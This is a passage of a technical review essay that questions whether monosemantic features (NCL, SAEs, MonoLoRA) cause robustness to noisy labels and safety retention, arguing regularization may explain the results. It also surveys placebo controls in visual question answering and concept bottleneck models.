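Zhang and colleagues start from contrastive learning, which trains an image network without labels. The trainer makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The network $f$ turns each copy into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for two copies of the same photograph and dissimilar for different photographs. Let $p=f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ for a copy $x$ and its partner $x^+$, and let $q_i=f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$ for copies $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ of other photographs. Each of these is an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The loss is

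$$\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\,q_i-p}\Big),$$

which falls as $p$ rises and as the $q_i$ fall. It depends on the features only through inner products, and rotating all the features together leaves every inner product unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, point out that training therefore has no reason to line up a concept with a single dimension. Their remedy, non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), keeps the loss but replaces $f(x)$ with $f_+(x)=\max(f(x),0)$.

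When all entries are non-negative, the terms of an inner product can't cancel. Two unlike photographs can only have an inner product near zero if they activate different dimensions, so the loss pushes the features towards sparsity. In tests by Wang and colleagues, about 90 percent of the dimensions were zero for any one image. Most rotations of such features would create negative entries, so the constraint also fixes the axes. The constraint can also waste capacity. In one example, 86 of 512 dimensions stayed at zero for every image.

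A theoretical result suggests that these features should be useful. Wang and colleagues assume that photographs fall into hidden classes and that the two copies of a photograph behave like independent draws from one class. For a closely related loss, with one dimension per class, they prove that in an optimal solution, each dimension is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to the corresponding class. A classifier trained on such features would have little to learn, and a few wrong labels would do it little harm. The non-negativity constraint would then have led to the right basis, in the sense of the 100-value example.

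Zhang and colleagues also tested an SAE attached to a finished network of the ordinary kind. It computes

$$z(x)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(f(x)-b)\big),$$

where $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b$ are trained to reconstruct $f(x)$, and the classifier then uses $z(x)$ as its input. The dictionary has 2,048 directions, no more than the list it reconstructs, and 256 of them are active at a time.

The paper measures how monosemantic a dimension is by its semantic consistency, which is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average was 1.0 percent for the ordinary network, 7.2 percent for the SAE and 12.3 percent for NCL.

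The score of 1.0 reflects how dense the ordinary contrastive features are. They are almost never zero, and with 100 equally common classes, a dimension that every image activates scores exactly 1 percent whatever it responds to most strongly. The score would therefore be 1.0 even if each dimension's strongest activations were perfectly coherent. With NCL, on average about seven in eight of the images that activate a dimension still come from outside its main class. Such a dimension might track something coherent that many classes share, such as fur, but this measure would not detect it.

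Later work on SAEs gives further reason not to assume that their features are monosemantic. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, describe SAE monosemanticity as unreliable. Cui et al., in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse. In models that handle both images and text, Pach et al. (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that sparsity was one of the two strongest influences on how monosemantic an SAE's neurons were. That makes it hard to vary monosemanticity while holding sparsity fixed, which a clean test of the claim would require.

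### Training a classifier on wrong labels

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear probe on its features, using labels with a known share of errors. They then tested the probe on correct labels. Even at a noise rate of 90 percent, the correct label is eleven times as common as any particular wrong one (10 percent against about 0.9 percent), because the wrong labels are spread over 99 other classes. A probe can therefore find the correct label if it averages over many similar images, but not if it fits each image separately.

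These ImageNet-100 accuracies come from Zhang and colleagues' October 2024 version. The published values are nearly the same, with error bars of at most 0.2 to 0.4 points.

| Wrong labels (%) | Ordinary features | SAE features | NCL features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| 60 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| 90 | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of much smaller images, NCL lowered accuracy by 1.7 points with clean labels and raised it by 9.2 points with 90 percent label noise. This pattern is a common sign of regularization, but the right features would also produce it.

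A little algebra narrows down what the cause can be. If gradient descent starts a linear probe at zero, the probe's weights are always a weighted sum of the training images' features. Its score for class $c$ on a new image $x$ is therefore

$$s_c(x)=\sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, f(x_i)^\top f(x),$$

where $x_i$ are the training images and the numbers $\alpha_{ic}$ depend only on the labels and on inner products between training images. Now apply one random rotation to all the NCL features. Every dimension becomes a jumble of concepts, and semantic consistency falls to about 1 percent. But the inner products stay the same, so the probe makes exactly the same predictions. Adding weight decay doesn't change this, and random starting weights should change it very little.

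So the probe's protection could come from the inner products between images, but not from the readability of single dimensions. Two photographs that share no active NCL dimension have an inner product of zero, so a wrong label on one adds nothing to the other's score. This keeps much of Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which is that better separation stops the classifier from fitting noise. But the separation that matters here is between groups of images, and it would remain after a rotation that made every dimension unreadable. Running the probe on rotated features would take minutes and would confirm or refute this.

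An appendix to the paper contains a comparison that deserves more attention than it gets. Contrastive networks consist of a backbone and a small extra network, the projector, whose output goes into the loss. Most users throw the projector away after training. Zhang and colleagues kept it, because NCL applies its constraint to the projector's output, and all the accuracies above come from probes on that output. They also tried probing the backbone:

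| Features | Clean labels | 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, backbone | 68.6 | 9.7 |
| NCL, backbone | 69.5 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary, projector | 66.8 | 34.4 |
| NCL, projector | 66.7 | 48.1 |

Moving the probe from the backbone to the projector raises the ordinary network's accuracy under heavy noise by 24.7 points. NCL adds another 13.7. Nearly two thirds of the total improvement therefore comes from probing a different layer of a network that was not trained to be interpretable. The projector receives only the backbone's output, so it can discard or rearrange information about the image but can't add any. Doing so lowers accuracy on clean labels by 1.8 points.

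Zhang and colleagues take the absence of a gap at the backbone as support for their view, since nothing makes the backbone's features monosemantic. This result shows that the gain arises where the constraint acts, but any other constraint applied at the same place could produce the same result.

Reducing the number of active features in the SAE also looked like strengthening a regularization penalty. With 90 percent noise, accuracy rose from 38.9 percent with 1,024 active features to 43.1 percent with 512 and about 46 percent with 256 or fewer. With clean labels, it fell from 66.8 percent with 1,024 active features to 64.2 percent with 64.

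Zhang and colleagues did test one remedy unrelated to interpretability, a loss function for noisy labels called symmetric cross-entropy. At a noise rate of 95 percent it improved the probes, and adding SAE or NCL features improved them further. The further gain is some evidence that the features do something the loss function does not. But Zhang and colleagues trained every probe for 50 passes through the data and reported no results with fewer passes or stronger weight decay, the usual ways to stop a linear classifier from fitting wrong labels.

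The results with noisy images are harder for a sceptic to explain. The probe was trained on clean images with correct labels and tested on noisy ones, so it had no wrong labels to overfit. With strong Gaussian noise, accuracy was 28.9 percent for ordinary features and 33.3 percent for NCL. On sketches of the same objects, it was 23.5 and 25.2 percent respectively. These gains are much smaller than those with wrong labels, but a little extra weight decay on the probe might well fail to reproduce them. They therefore seem a better place to look for an effect of the features themselves.

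### Fine-tuning on few labels

A probe leaves the network as it is. In the next set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, again by changing one thing. Ordinary fine-tuning gives each class $c$ a list of weights $w_c$ and lowers the loss $-\log\big(\exp(f(x)^\top w_y)/\sum_c\exp(f(x)^\top w_c)\big)$ for an image $x$ of class $y$. Non-negative fine-tuning uses

$$-\log\frac{\exp(f_+(x)^\top w_y)}{\sum_c \exp(f_+(x)^\top w_c)}.$$

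Only the features have to be non-negative, so the class weights can still be negative. The ReLU that removes negative values also blocks the training signal to every feature it sets to zero, so training on each image adjusts only some of the features.

They fine-tuned on different shares of the ImageNet-100 training images, with these accuracies:

| Images used (%) | Training, ordinary | Training, non-negative | New images, ordinary | New images, non-negative |
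|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.5 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| 20 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| 50 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 |

The constrained network fits its training images less well but does better on new ones, and its advantage shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.5 as the training set grows. This pattern is typical of regularization. Wrong labels widen the gap, from 0.5 points with clean labels to about 13 at a noise rate of 90 percent.

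None of this contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who call monosemantic fine-tuning an effective regularizer. The dispute is over whether monosemanticity itself causes the regularization. In support of their view, semantic consistency rose from 2.1 to 18.4 percent when they fine-tuned on a fifth of the images. But one ReLU changed the consistency, the sparsity and the amount of learning at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

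The paper does not include an ordinary run with enough weight decay, dropout or early stopping to bring its training accuracy down to 83.6 percent. If such a run had also reached about 53 percent accuracy on new images, there would be no reason to credit non-negativity in particular. If it had stayed near 49 percent, the case for the features would be much stronger. The paper used the same weight decay for pretraining every network and varied neither that nor dropout.

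### MonoLoRA and the safety scores

For language models, Zhang and colleagues put the same ReLU into LoRA and called the result MonoLoRA. The formula appears in the first version of the paper and is missing from the published one. With $\sigma$ for the ReLU, a layer computes

$$y = W_0x+\sigma\big(A\,\sigma(B\,\sigma(x))\big).$$

The innermost ReLU sets the negative entries of the layer's input to zero. The matrix $B$ and the middle ReLU reduce the result to eight non-negative numbers, since the rank is 8. Because of the outer ReLU, the update can raise an entry of the layer's output but never lower it.

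This constraint doesn't obviously make the model easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues applied MonoLoRA to the query and value maps of each attention layer, which help determine which parts of the text the model attends to and what it copies from them. The sign of an entry in a value map is arbitrary, because flipping it along with the matching weights in the next matrix leaves the model's behavior unchanged. After such a flip, MonoLoRA would have to push that entry in the direction that has the opposite effect on the model's behavior. The constraint's effect on the value maps therefore depends on which signs the original training happened to produce.

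They argue that the update is monosemantic because it is sparse, with 37 to 46 percent of its internal activations at zero. But a ReLU applied to random numbers centred on zero would set half of them to zero, so this sparsity is little evidence of monosemanticity. By comparison, NCL features were about 90 percent zero.

MonoLoRA's ReLUs also turn the update into a small non-linear network, so it isn't simply a weaker LoRA. The network can represent functions that $AB$ can't, but an engineer can't merge it into the original weights. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the update changes each layer's output, so we don't know how strongly MonoLoRA constrains fine-tuning.

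Repeating the experiment also poses a practical problem. LoRA normally starts with the outer matrix, here $A$, at zero, so that fine-tuning begins from the unchanged model. The outer ReLU would then receive exactly zero, where a standard ReLU passes back no training signal, so MonoLoRA would never learn. It did learn, so Zhang and colleagues must have changed either the starting values or the ReLU's training signal. They don't report which in the paper, and the instructions they published with their code cover only the image experiments. If they changed the starting values, that is another difference between MonoLoRA and LoRA.

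They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and Dolly, a dataset of instructions with written answers. Two automatic judges, ShieldGemma and a model trained on the BeaverTails safety dataset, scored the answers to risky prompts, with lower scores for safer answers. They measured task performance on SST2 by accuracy and on Dolly by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

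| Data | Model | ShieldGemma average | BeaverTails | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.90 | 88.65 |
| SST2 | LoRA | 7.90 | 20.60 | 92.78 |
| SST2 | MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.00 | 94.84 |
| Dolly | Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.90 | 10.21 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 6.12 | 23.80 | 14.08 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.60 | 14.48 |

MonoLoRA learned both tasks at least as well as LoRA, so it didn't stay safe by failing to learn them. On SST2 it also had the lowest ShieldGemma score in all four harm categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. On Dolly its ShieldGemma advantage nearly disappeared. LoRA raised the score by 1.29, MonoLoRA raised it by only 0.08 less, and MonoLoRA's harassment score was slightly worse than LoRA's.

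The BeaverTails judge's scores show almost the opposite pattern. By this measure, LoRA did no damage on SST2, where its score of 20.60 is slightly safer than the original model's 20.90. On Dolly, LoRA added 2.9 points and MonoLoRA avoided 1.2 of them. So no dataset shows a clear benefit from MonoLoRA under both judges.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. All the BeaverTails scores fall on exact tenths, as they would if each were a percentage of 1,000 answers, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 samples. For two independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce this error, but the safety table has no error bars or repeated runs.

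The training schedules might also explain the result. Both runs used 5,000 examples, but the SST2 run went through them 20 times and the Dolly run once. The only large safety gain came from the SST2 run, where the task needs only one-word answers. Stopping that run after two or three passes might have avoided much of the damage that MonoLoRA is supposed to prevent. The extra repetition wouldn't easily explain why MonoLoRA scored as safer than the untouched model. The datasets also differ in other ways, including answer length, so the schedule is only a possible cause.

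Neither the main text nor the appendix contains a comparison that could settle this. Both methods used rank 8, a dropout rate of 0.1 and the same learning rate, and Zhang and colleagues didn't vary these settings. They report no early stopping, weight-decay sweep or KL penalty, and no LoRA run with an update of the same size as MonoLoRA's. The appendix includes results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the original model and both models fine-tuned on Dolly averaged 0.47. MonoLoRA therefore made its small gains on Dolly without losing general knowledge, but LoRA hadn't lost any either.

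A placebo would be easy to build by giving each unit of the update a fixed random sign and letting the update push that unit only in the direction of its sign. This keeps the sparsity and the ReLUs and removes only the non-negativity. If signs in the value maps are arbitrary, the placebo should work about as well as MonoLoRA there.

MonoLoRA also uses no information about safety, unlike other ways of protecting a model during fine-tuning. *SaLoRA* (2025) uses harmful prompts to find the features to leave alone, and *CSULoRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, AlignGuard-LoRA, as a regularizer that limits drift in alignment. If a constraint developed without harmful prompts preserves refusals, a general effect on learning is the more natural explanation.

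### The toy theory

Zhang and colleagues support their experiments with a small mathematical model of two concepts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is independently zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if $x_1>x_2$ and 0 if not. A network with room for a single number can store $x_1$ alone, which they call the monosemantic feature, or $x_1-x_2$, which they call the polysemantic one.

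They measure how well a feature $\nu$ separates the two labels by

$$J(\nu)=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma_0\sigma_1},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the feature's averages for each label and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ its standard deviations. With correct labels, $J$ is 6.2 for $x_1$ and 10.2 for $x_1-x_2$. They then flip each label with probability $\eta$ and prove two things for $\eta$ below one half. $J$ falls by a larger proportion for $x_1-x_2$ than for $x_1$, and from $\eta=0.25$ upwards $x_1$ has the higher $J$. They conclude that monosemantic features separate classes better under heavy noise.

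But the label is the sign of $x_1-x_2$, so a classifier that checks whether this feature is positive is always right. Flipping fewer than half of the labels at random doesn't change which label is more common at any value of the feature, so with enough data the same rule remains the best one and still gets every clean test case right. Under the theorem, $x_1$ is the better feature, but the best rule based on it alone predicts 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.375 and is right 77 percent of the time.

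The problem is that $J$ depends on the units. Doubling a feature doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, so $J$ halves, although no classifier would perform any worse. At $\eta=0.25$, $J$ is about 2.1 for both features. Dividing $x_1-x_2$ by two raises its $J$ to about 4.2 and eliminates the supposed crossover.

Fisher's criterion, $(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2/(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2)$, doesn't depend on units. With correct labels it is 1.25 for $x_1$ and 3.80 for $x_1-x_2$. At $\eta=0.25$ these values fall to 0.21 and 0.39, and $x_1-x_2$ has the higher value at every noise rate below one half. The same correction undoes a parallel theorem about noise in the inputs.

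The claim about proportions still holds because units cancel in it, but it has a mundane explanation. Wrongly labelled examples widen each group, and widen it more when the two groups are further apart, so a feature that separates the classes well can lose more separation.

In a larger simulation in the paper, with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions, the label is whichever concept is largest. Here the monosemantic features do give higher accuracy under noise. With 90 percent wrong labels, the monosemantic version scored 31 percent and the polysemantic version 26 percent. With clean labels, the polysemantic version scored higher, at 58 percent compared with 50 percent.

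The monosemantic version, however, keeps only 20 of the 40 concepts. The largest concept is among those 20 half of the time, which roughly explains the clean score of 50 percent. So the two versions differ in how many concepts they keep as well as in whether they mix them, and keeping fewer is a bottleneck. The two-concept model has the same flaw. A test of mixing alone would compare $(x_1,\,x_2)$ with $(x_1-x_2,\,x_1+x_2)$. Both pairs keep all the information, and a linear classifier can draw exactly the same boundaries with either.

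Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that this is what superposition means, since a network mixes concepts when it represents more of them than it has room to keep separate. But the toy model then explains robustness by how much less the network represents, which is the same as the limited-learning explanation.

### The dimensions behind the most robust classes

Their best evidence compares classes within one network. In the probe trained on ImageNet-100 with 90 percent wrong labels, they looked at the dimension with the largest weight for each class. For boathouses, the class with the highest accuracy, the images that most activated this dimension were all boathouses. For jeans, the class with the lowest accuracy, the top images came from many classes.

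The pattern held beyond these two. For every test image, Zhang and colleagues found the dimension with the highest activation and looked up its semantic consistency. On ImageNet-100 the average was 22.5 percent for correctly classified images and 14.9 percent for misclassified ones. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 16.3 and 9.4 percent.

This result is harder to explain as regularization than any other in the paper. All the images go through the same network and probe, so the overall strength of the constraint can't differ between the groups. If a regularizer treats all features alike, there is no particular reason to expect the accurate predictions to rely on the more consistent dimensions.

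But some classes are easier than others. Boathouses look alike and usually stand beside water, whereas jeans appear in photographs of many different things. A class whose images resemble each other is likely both to get its own dimension and to be classified correctly despite noisy labels, even if neither causes the other. The definition of consistency adds to this problem, because a dimension is consistent when its images mostly share a class label. Such a dimension is nearly a detector for that class, so we should expect it to help predict the class.

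The numbers are also inconsistent. With 100 classes, no dimension can score below 1 percent, so the ordinary network, which averages 1.0 percent, can't have dimensions that score 15 or 22. Zhang and colleagues describe the network in this analysis only as contrastive. They may have used the NCL network or counted only strong activations.

Two changes would make this a much better test. One is to predict how much accuracy each class loses between clean and noisy labels, since a class that is merely easy should do well on both. The other is to train several networks from different random starts. A class will have a more consistent dimension in some networks than in others, while the difficulty of its photographs stays the same. If its accuracy under noise rose with the consistency of its dimension, class difficulty could not explain the pattern. The rotation argument implies that, for a linear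 probe, any such link must come from the inner products between images, so the analysis should measure those too.

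## Replacing meaningful explanations with random ones

Zhang and colleagues never compared MonoLoRA with a placebo, but researchers working on image models have run such comparisons since 2020. They keep the loss, the data, the training schedule and the weight of the constraint, and replace only its meaningful content. If people have marked the important parts of a picture, the experimenter substitutes random marks. Random words can stand in for named concepts, and random directions for SAE features or for chosen subspaces of the weights. The gain from the real constraint then splits into two parts:

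$$\text{real}-\text{none}=(\text{real}-\text{placebo})+(\text{placebo}-\text{none}).$$

The difference in results between real explanations and placebo (random) ones is meant to measure the effect of the explanations' content. The difference between placebo explanations and no constraint is meant to measure everything else the constraint does. These two differences always add up to the constraint's total effect, but they separate content from everything else only if the placebo restricts learning about as much as the real explanations do and causes no harm of its own. Several published placebos fail at least one of these conditions.

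### Random cues in visual question answering

A visual question answering (VQA) model picks an answer to a question about a photograph. Such models often guess from the wording of the question alone. The dataset VQA-CPv2 makes this detectable by changing how common each answer is between training and test. Among its yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test, so a model that has learned to answer "no" does badly.

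In 2019, two methods called HINT and SCR tried to solve this by making models rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. Both measure the influence of region $i$ on an answer $a$ by

$$S(a,v_i)=\sum_k \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ik}},$$

where $v_i$ is the list of numbers that describes the region and $P(a)$ is the model's probability for the answer. HINT penalizes the model when it ranks the regions differently from people. SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one, or when the region that matters most for the correct answer influences a wrong answer even more. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points, and their developers credited better visual grounding, meaning that the model answers from the relevant part of the image.

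Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that explanation with placebos. They took a trained model called UpDn and fine-tuned it with each method, using cues that score the importance of every region. One version used the human scores. Another inverted them, replacing each score $s$ with $1-s$. A further version used random numbers between 0 and 1, and the last drew new random numbers on every pass through the data. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

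| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The content of the human cues accounts for at most 0.2 of the 8 or 9 points gained. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points, and Shrestha and colleagues think the methods work by making the model forget which answers were common in training. Results on VQAv2 support this. Its answer frequencies don't change between training and test, and human cues lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4 to 61.3 with either method.

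They then built a regularizer that uses no cues at all. It adds a penalty for giving any answer a score above zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(P,A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P,\mathbf{0}),$$

where $P$ is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers, $A$ holds the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two such lists. Fine-tuned with this penalty on a fixed 1 percent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 percent.

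The penalty without cues did about as well on the test, even though it cut training accuracy by only 6 points. This also answers an objection to the placebos. With SCR, random cues cut training accuracy by 14 points and human cues by only 8, so the human cues' useful content might have compensated for a weaker constraint. The penalty without cues also reduced accuracy less on VQAv2, where the model scored 62.6 percent.

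How the penalty works is less clear. If a flexible model reached the minimum of this loss, every score would be the answer's true probability divided by $1+\lambda$, so the top answer would stay the same. The gain therefore probably comes from the way a short fine-tuning run disturbs the model. Forgetting is a reasonable name for that, but Shrestha and colleagues didn't show what the model forgot.

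### What equal accuracy leaves open

Shrestha and colleagues compared the versions of each method with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, and every p-value was 0.3 or higher. This doesn't prove that the versions are equal, because a test can miss a real difference when the data are noisy. A claim of equality needs a confidence interval for the difference. If the five runs of each version had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.7 points either way. An observed advantage of 0.1 points would then be compatible with a true advantage as large as 0.8, a tenth of HINT's gain, which would still support their conclusion. But they averaged over the five runs before testing, so their p-values reflect variation between questions, not between training runs.

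They also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. HINT with human cues agreed with its placebos on 90 to 92 percent of questions and with the unconstrained model on 84 percent. They take the high overlap as a sign that the versions don't work in fundamentally different ways.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models whose accuracy differs by 8 points must disagree on at least 8 percent of questions, so the unconstrained model could not have agreed with the constrained one on more than 92 percent. The two versions with random cues agreed on 97 percent. Human cues thus seem to have changed which questions the model got right, but not how many.

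A breakdown by type of answer, in the paper's appendix, points the same way:

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| SCR, human cues | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty without cues | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from yes/no questions, where it helps most to stop the model from favoring "no" because it was common in training. On open-ended questions, human cues beat random ones by 2.9 points. The penalty without cues does almost as well as the human cues, so most of that difference comes from the random cues lowering accuracy. An experimenter who compared only human and random cues might credit the human cues with all 2.9 points.

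Human cues did improve grounding somewhat. With HINT, the rank correlation between the model's use of regions and people's scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for random cues. For 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's, the most influential region was among the three that people rated most relevant. Both shares were higher than with the placebos. The evidence for SCR is mixed, since inverted cues gave a higher correlation than human ones. At least for HINT, the constraint changed what the model relied on and raised its accuracy, but the change in reliance explains almost none of the accuracy gain. Similarly, a safety paper that shows more readable features and fewer harmful answers in the same model has not shown that the first caused the second.

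### A reply with better results

Equal accuracy might also mean that the test doesn't reward the content of the explanations. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked how often models answered correctly without good grounding. Among the VQA-CPv2 questions with human marks, UpDn answered 36 percent correctly with bad grounding and only 14 percent correctly with good grounding. A method could improve grounding a lot on such a test without improving the score.

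They built a stricter test from another dataset, GQA. Their models receive each image as a list of described objects, so they could, for example, change a cat into a dog in the description, keep the question, and require the new answer. On this test, correct answers with bad grounding made up only about 3 to 6 percent of the total. UpDn scored 16 percent at first and 64 percent after training on descriptions that were consistently accurate for the relevant objects. A placebo comparison would be more informative on this test than on VQA-CPv2, because a model can hardly succeed on it without using the right content.

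Some methods do benefit from correct marks, even on tests with shifted answer frequencies. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models to answer correctly when they saw only the marked regions and to be uncertain when they saw only the unmarked ones. The models also had to ignore changes to unmarked regions and rank regions in a way that resembled the marks. Depending on the dataset, the marks came from people or from the information used to generate the questions. As a further control, they trained a model with random regions hidden, a regularizer that needs no marks. The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests.

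| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Correct marks also raised accuracy on unshifted CLEVR-XAI questions, from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. Shrestha and colleagues had argued that real grounding should help on familiar as well as shifted data, and HINT and SCR had not met that requirement. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, HINT and SCR scored 38.0 and 37.3 percent, both below the model trained with random regions hidden.

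The placebo, which used random marks, did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets because the model often had to give the right answer while the relevant object was hidden and be uncertain while it was in view. On CLEVR-XAI, correct marks beat random marks by 10.5 points, ordinary training by 7.0, and random hiding by 4.7. The 4.7-point gap is the best estimate of how much correct marks help. The 10.5-point gap also includes the harm done by random marks.

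Ying and colleagues also checked whether measures of grounding predict accuracy on shifted data. Across their UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, accuracy on ordinary data correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding the grounding measures didn't improve the prediction. So even where correct marks help, a better grounding score is a poor guide to a model's accuracy on shifted data.

### Concept bottlenecks and a missing placebo

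Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then predict the label from those, are another natural place for a placebo. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the modern version and tested it on knee X-rays and bird photographs. Their joint training minimizes

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big),$$

where $g$ predicts the concepts $c_j$ from the image $x$, and $f$ predicts the label $y$ from the output of $g$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. Their standard model has the same narrow middle layer but no concept loss, so it already controls for the width of the layer. Removing the narrow layer altogether barely changed the standard model's error on birds, from 17.5 to 17.3 percent.

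On ordinary photographs, the bird bottlenecks had errors of 20 to 24 percent, worse than the standard model. They did much better than the standard model when each species appeared against one kind of background in training and another in the test. In that experiment, the standard model's error was 62.7 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the jointly trained bottleneck.

Learning concepts seems to have kept the model from relying on backgrounds, but it's unclear whether the concepts' meaning mattered. Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird labels by majority vote, so all training photographs of a species share the same 112 yes/no labels, which in effect form a code for that species. A good placebo would swap these codes among species, so that crows get the code for gulls and gulls the code for wrens. This would remove only the connection between the codes and the birds' appearance. The number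 of concepts, how common each one is and which ones occur together would stay the same, and every species would still have a consistent code.

If the swapped codes also brought the error down to about 48 percent, the benefit would come from predicting many labels that species share. An error near 63 percent would mean that the labels must describe something visible to help. The second outcome seems more likely, because black wings are easier to recognize across species than membership in an arbitrary list of species, which a network could just as well learn from the backgrounds. The published comparison on shifted backgrounds did not test swapped codes. It also left out a model that Koh and colleagues tested elsewhere, which learned to predict the concepts but did not have to base its final answer on them. That model had the lowest error on ordinary bird photographs, at 16.2 percent.

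Koh and colleagues set the strength of the constraint, $\lambda$, to 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds, and Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that results depend heavily on this choice. A placebo run therefore has to cover the same range of $\lambda$ as the real run.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data in which the concepts are unrelated to the label, so a model that used only the concepts would have to guess. With continuous concept scores, the bottleneck model still classified most examples correctly. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

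Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure the leak for a single concept as

$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)}{H(y)}-\frac{I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ the predicted score and $y$ the label. $H(y)$ is the number of bits needed to identify the label, and $I$ is the number of those bits that the concept or score supplies. With 200 equally common species, $H(y)$ is 7.6 bits. A true yes/no concept shared by half the species supplies one bit, or 13 percent. If the predicted score supplied three bits, the leak would be 26 percent.

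In their tests, continuous scores leaked more than yes/no ones. Models with accurate concepts and accurate labels could still leak and base their concepts on the wrong parts of the image, so high concept accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leaks using the few concepts whose true values correlate least with the label. It predicts the label from these concepts twice, once with their true values and once with the model's scores. If the model's scores predict the label better, that indicates a leak. A score may also contain information about other concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats as a separate kind of leakage.

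Leaks make placebos hard to interpret. If concept scores can carry any information, a bottleneck with meaningless concepts may match one with real concepts because neither restricts the model much. That would show that the concept names didn't produce the accuracy, but the names might still be useful in a bottleneck without leaks. Rounding the scores in both versions removes most of the problem and seems to lower accuracy only slightly. For the standard design, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports accuracies of 67.5 percent with continuous scores and 67.3 percent with yes/no concepts on birds, and 39.3 and 38.0 percent on CIFAR-100.

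Leakage probably doesn't explain the result with shifted backgrounds. In one version of their model, Koh and colleagues trained the final stage only on true yes/no concepts, so it couldn't learn to use hidden information in the scores. That version's error was also 48.2 percent.

Correcting a concept's value by hand also tests whether its name matters. On X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with their true values, which cut the prediction error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. In a jointly trained model with $\lambda=0.01$, replacing concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. The final stage of that model must have relied on something in the concept scores other than what the names describe.

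### Random words in place of descriptions

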